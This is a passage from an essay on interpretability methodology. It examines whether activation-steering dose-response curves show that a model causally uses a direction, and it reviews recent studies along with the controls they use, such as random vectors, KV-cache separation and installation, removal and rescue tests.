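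*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes a test of whether a model uses an edited value. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a list of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers added the average difference between the activations for the bit's two values at the token where the model had just written it, and left the written text unchanged. If the model uses the edited bit, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state.

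This happened in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension. Changing the next move changed the model's next state to match. A vector that merely pushed the model towards one answer would not produce that pattern.

Conventional steering reached the target state in 64 per cent of held-out cases in the first version of the task, so its outputs alone might suggest that it was the same intervention as the matching edit. But the steering vector was 2.19 times as long, and at most 13.4 per cent of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. It may have acted through another representation of the state, or later layers may have converted it into the right one. The model had been trained to write out its states, so the experiment illustrates the standard of proof but does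 not show how often ordinary steering meets it.

A failure to steer is equally weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear measure detected five families of factual concepts at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering with average differences had no effect there. Even a direction that can be used to detect a concept perfectly may steer poorly. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) trained a probe that separated headings for code from headings for reasoning almost perfectly in Llama-3.1-70B. Steering along the probe's direction suppressed tool use far less than steering along the average difference did.

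### Many vectors can produce the same behaviour

Even when a model does use something that v affects, its behaviour may not identify v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this claim. Let o be the model's logits and J the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation h. For small α,

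o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Suppose that a vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Under this approximation, steering with v + v₀ therefore gives the same logits as steering with v. The same holds for v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors in different directions have the same dose-response curve.

The theorem assumes that the network is smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts bring out different values of the trait, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the output. It also holds only where the linear approximation does, and only if a suitable v₀ exists. That last condition is harder to meet than the paper suggests. A Jacobian with 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns can have full rank, in which case every direction affects the logits at least slightly. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have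 to have no effect on any of them, but the proof assumes that the same directions have no effect for every prompt. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that many directions have little effect, so many vectors have nearly the same curve.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built each v from 50 contrast pairs, made a second version by adding a random vector at right angles to it, and used trained classifiers to score the text from both versions. They counted the two versions as equivalent if their average scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from principal component analysis also gave scores within 0.27 standard deviations of the originals,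 although their cosines with the originals ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. The main test added a vector of length one to a steering vector at its raw length, so the change may have been small. A separate test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the logits directly. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as adding v did. In Llama, it moved them 54 to 84 per cent as far. The later layers therefore did not ignore the perpendicular vectors.

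The paper nevertheless counts this test as support, because the shift was smaller than the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector of the same length. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. The vectors were equivalent only according to the trait classifiers, and the outputs themselves differed. Equivalence also failed in some cases when the researchers compared sets of prompts, with differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reaching about 0.7 standard deviations.

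For step 4 of the argument, equivalence on the chosen readout is enough to create a problem. Suppose the readout is 2h₁, so the later layers ignore the second coordinate, h₂. The activations on two kinds of prompt differ by (1, 3), so the readout differs by 2. The table compares four steering vectors. Its third column shows what happens to that natural difference when a researcher removes each activation's projection on the vector.

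| Steering vector | Effect of adding it once | Difference in readout after removing the projection | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 200% |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 3.6 | −80% |

All four vectors have the same dose-response curve, a straight line with a slope of 2, but removing them gives contributions from −80 to 200 per cent. The average difference, (1, 3), gives a sensible answer because it comes from the model's natural variation, but its steering curve does not distinguish it from the others.

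### Why a rising curve can come from a mixed direction

A steering vector can also mix two features that both matter. Suppose that the polite replies in a contrast set are also longer than the rude ones. The average difference is then v = p + q, where p carries politeness and q carries length. If a unit of p raises the readout by a and a unit of q raises it by b, the response is

readout = starting value + α(a + b)

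The whole effect comes from politeness if a = 2 and b = 0, and from length if a = 0 and b = 2. In both cases the curve is the same, rising steadily with α and falling when α is negative, as one would expect from a politeness vector. Testing more values of α can't distinguish these cases, because p and q are always added in the same proportions.

The same problem arises in epidemiology. In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One was a dose gradient, such as the rise in lung cancer death rates with the number of cigarettes people smoke each day. An alternative explanation would have to involve something that increases in step with smoking, which rules out many candidates. But Hill did not think any of the nine considerations alone could settle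 whether an association is causal.

A gradient fails as evidence for a supposed cause when another cause increases along with it. For example, Down's syndrome becomes more frequent with birth order because later children tend to have older mothers, and the risk rises with the mother's age.

Steering has a large advantage over studies of this kind because the researcher sets the dose. Suppose a model refuses more often on prompts whose natural activations extend further along v. Harmful content might cause both the activation and the refusal, without either causing the other. Choosing α independently of the prompt rules out that explanation. Running every prompt at every dose is even better than random assignment, because the groups then can't differ by chance.

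Neither design shows which part of the steering vector v produces the effect. Similarly, a randomised trial of a pill with two ingredients can show that the pill works, but finding out which ingredient is responsible requires groups that receive each one alone. The equivalent for steering is to vary p and q separately, or to rebuild v from pairs that match in length. Researchers can do this only if they have thought of length as a possible cause. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that no method can recover sentiment and topic as separate variables from data in which they always change together.

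A readout chosen for one feature may also miss changes in another. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of emotion vectors increases steadily with strength. In Qwen2.5 models, strengths of 0.03 or more also produced Chinese words that fitted the emotion. These words describe how the emotion feels or makes someone act, and the paper takes this as a sign that the vectors encode experience instead of vocabulary. A simpler reading is that the vectors change the language as well as the mood. A judge who scored only emotion would record the steady increase but miss the change in language.

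### Effects that travel through the generated text

Steering changes the words a model writes, and those words then influence what it writes next. Suppose steering raises the chance of a gloomy first sentence from 10 to 40 per cent, and the second sentence is gloomy 80 per cent of the time after a gloomy first sentence and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The chance of a gloomy second sentence then rises from 17 to 38 per cent, even if steering has no direct effect on it. A score for the whole text combines steering's direct effect with this feedback.

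Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the two. They made a steering vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, then had models write about two imaginary places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model wrote six passages about each zone. The researchers steered it during the passages about one zone, picked at random, and turned the steering off before asking which zone it would continue in. Random assignment matters because a model may prefer one of the names.

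As a transformer processes text, it stores keys and values for every token, and attention uses these at later tokens. This store, the KV cache, keeps a trace of the steering after the steering has stopped. Berg and Kaiser therefore measured each choice twice, once with the original cache and once after the model had reprocessed the same transcript without steering. Let m be the log-probability of choosing the steered zone minus that of choosing the other. Then

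text channel = m(unsteered cache)

hidden-state channel = m(original cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In OLMo-2-32B, the effects through the text and through the hidden states both grew with steering strength, so the words alone were enough to produce a dose-response curve for the final choice. A second experiment removed the text channel by having the model write all the passages without steering. The steering vector was applied only while the model reprocessed the passages about one zone, and the hidden-state effect was about the same size as before.

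The controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect changed sign. In the five models with a clear effect, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had less influence than the valence vector. In the other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, the hidden-state effect was not robust.

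Even so, the experiment shows the hidden-state channel only under steering. The two caches differ because the researchers added a vector to one of them, so the result doesn't show that pleasant text leaves a similar trace in ordinary use. It also doesn't establish what the vector represents. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya instead of the model, steering changed the model's own choice by almost the same amount, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. The vector seems to make the zone itself more or less attractive, regardless of who visited it.

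Berg and Kaiser also applied the same vector to the same text at successive training stages of OLMo. The effect was small in the base model and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Valence vectors made separately at each stage pointed in nearly the same direction. So the direction was present from early on, and training changed how strongly later computation responded to it. A slope measured by steering depends on both v and that response.

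In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) held the text fixed more simply, by steering only while a model gave a numerical answer. They asked eight models to rate their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and trained a probe for each state. Steering along the matching probe changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Going from negative to positive steering raised ratings by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points.

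By the argument at the start of this section, the models use these directions to rate themselves. Other results complicate that conclusion:

- **Specificity:** a rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Choosing a probe at random would give about eight. A finer comparison did find that ratings favoured their own probes slightly more than chance.
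- **Natural variation:** where the association was positive and significant, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0 per cent of the variance in ratings on average. The reading after the question explained 13.6 per cent.
- **Random directions:** in the two models that had this control, four of the eight probe effects were larger than all 20 random ones.

The question itself also moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Steering shows that the ratings respond to these directions at the moment of answering, but not that a rating reflects the model's state before the question or that each rating depends on its own direction.

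### The case for treating dose-response as causal evidence

Defenders of steering can reply that these alternatives are often far-fetched. Most random changes to an activation don't make text happier. Later layers learned to respond to the activations they received in training, so an orderly response to a direction suggests that the direction normally carries relevant information. If the effect also grows with α and reverses when α changes sign, it is less likely to be an accident.

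*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Choi and Weber trained probes on the activations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct as it classified the emotions in Reddit comments. They then steered the model along the line between anger and joy as it responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." The prompt has no emotional content, so any consistent emotion in the output must come from the steering.

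Three people rated 80 sentences without knowing how the researchers had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is strongly positive, sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29 and those steered towards anger 1.08. Choi and Weber conclude that the directions are "actively involved in the model's emotion-generation process". The most persuasive part of the result is that a direction found while the model was reading other people's comments also controlled what it wrote. This would be surprising if the probe had picked up an accident of the classification task.

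Choi and Weber used a single steering strength, so they have no dose-response curve, and their raters saw no unsteered or randomly steered sentences. The angry sentences scored only 2.43 out of 10 for coherence. About half of their tokens were recognisable words, and roughly 40 per cent of those were swear words. A vector that only promoted swear words would have received the same ratings. The joyful sentences are better evidence because they averaged 8.45 for coherence, but a vector that promoted cheerful words might do as well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* attributes steering effects mainly to the tokens that a vector promotes when it passes through the unembedding.

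The argument from training also weakens as the dose grows, because the later layers did not learn from activations far outside the natural range and may respond through hidden pathways. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vectors that worked where natural activations had failed were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. An orderly response to small doses is fair evidence that v overlaps with something the model uses, but it doesn't show that v is that thing or how much of the behaviour depends on it.

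### Tests that turn a steering effect into a claim about contribution

A component's contribution is the difference it makes at the values it normally takes. The most direct test therefore measures how much of a natural change in behaviour the component accounts for. Che and Li ran this test on a second feature, which is more active on familiar names. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher on questions that used a common name for something ("Battlefield Play4Free") than on questions that used a rare one ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole residual stream at that position from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so the feature didn't carry the information present at that position.

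They also propose three measurements, each a fraction of the natural difference between two kinds of prompt:

1. **Installation** gives the feature its value from a prompt that shows the behaviour, in a prompt that doesn't.
2. **Removal** does the reverse.
3. **Rescue** disturbs the model at an earlier point, restores the feature to its normal value, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns.

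Installation and removal swap activations in opposite directions, so the difference between their effects is an interaction. The table shows results for two individual features, directions that separate known from unknown entities, and a set of 147 features that earlier researchers linked to subject–verb agreement.

| Component | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
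| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

Steering only towards a behaviour can be misleading. The Llama direction's natural value is almost enough to make the model abstain, but removing it hardly reduces abstention. The feature that raised abstentions by 46 points under steering accounts for at most about a tenth of the natural difference, and with 148 pairs of prompts, the intervals for its share include zero.

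A low removal score can understate how much the model uses a component, because other components may hold the same information. Setting the refusal direction to its average for answered prompts at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the removal and rescue scores as the strength of use, although the larger of two noisy numbers tends to be too high. The scores also depend on how a value is written into the model. A second method matched the requested values of the agreement features more exactly, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56.

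None of these scores shows that the component is specific to the behaviour. A direction whose removal impaired the model's processing of all nouns would also score well on removal for verb agreement. A test of specificity applies the same change to unrelated behaviours, and applies other meaningful directions of the same length to the behaviour under study. Random vectors are a weaker control because they seldom encode anything that the later layers use. For the self-ratings, a full test would steer along each of the four probes and record all four ratings each time. If wellbeing ratings moved most under the interest probe, the dose-response curve for wellbeing could not be described as an effect specific to the wellbeing probe.

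The last requirement is to test on new prompts, because a vector can fit the wording, topics or answer letters of the examples that produced it. Smooth dose curves on those examples would not reveal this. Che and Li fixed their components, layers and methods before the final tests. They also wrote new nouns for the agreement task, since the published test set reused vocabulary from the examples used to choose the features. In Pythia-70M, on nouns that played no part in choosing the features, they found that swapping the 147 features removes 95 per cent of the 7.32-logit difference between singular and plural prompts.
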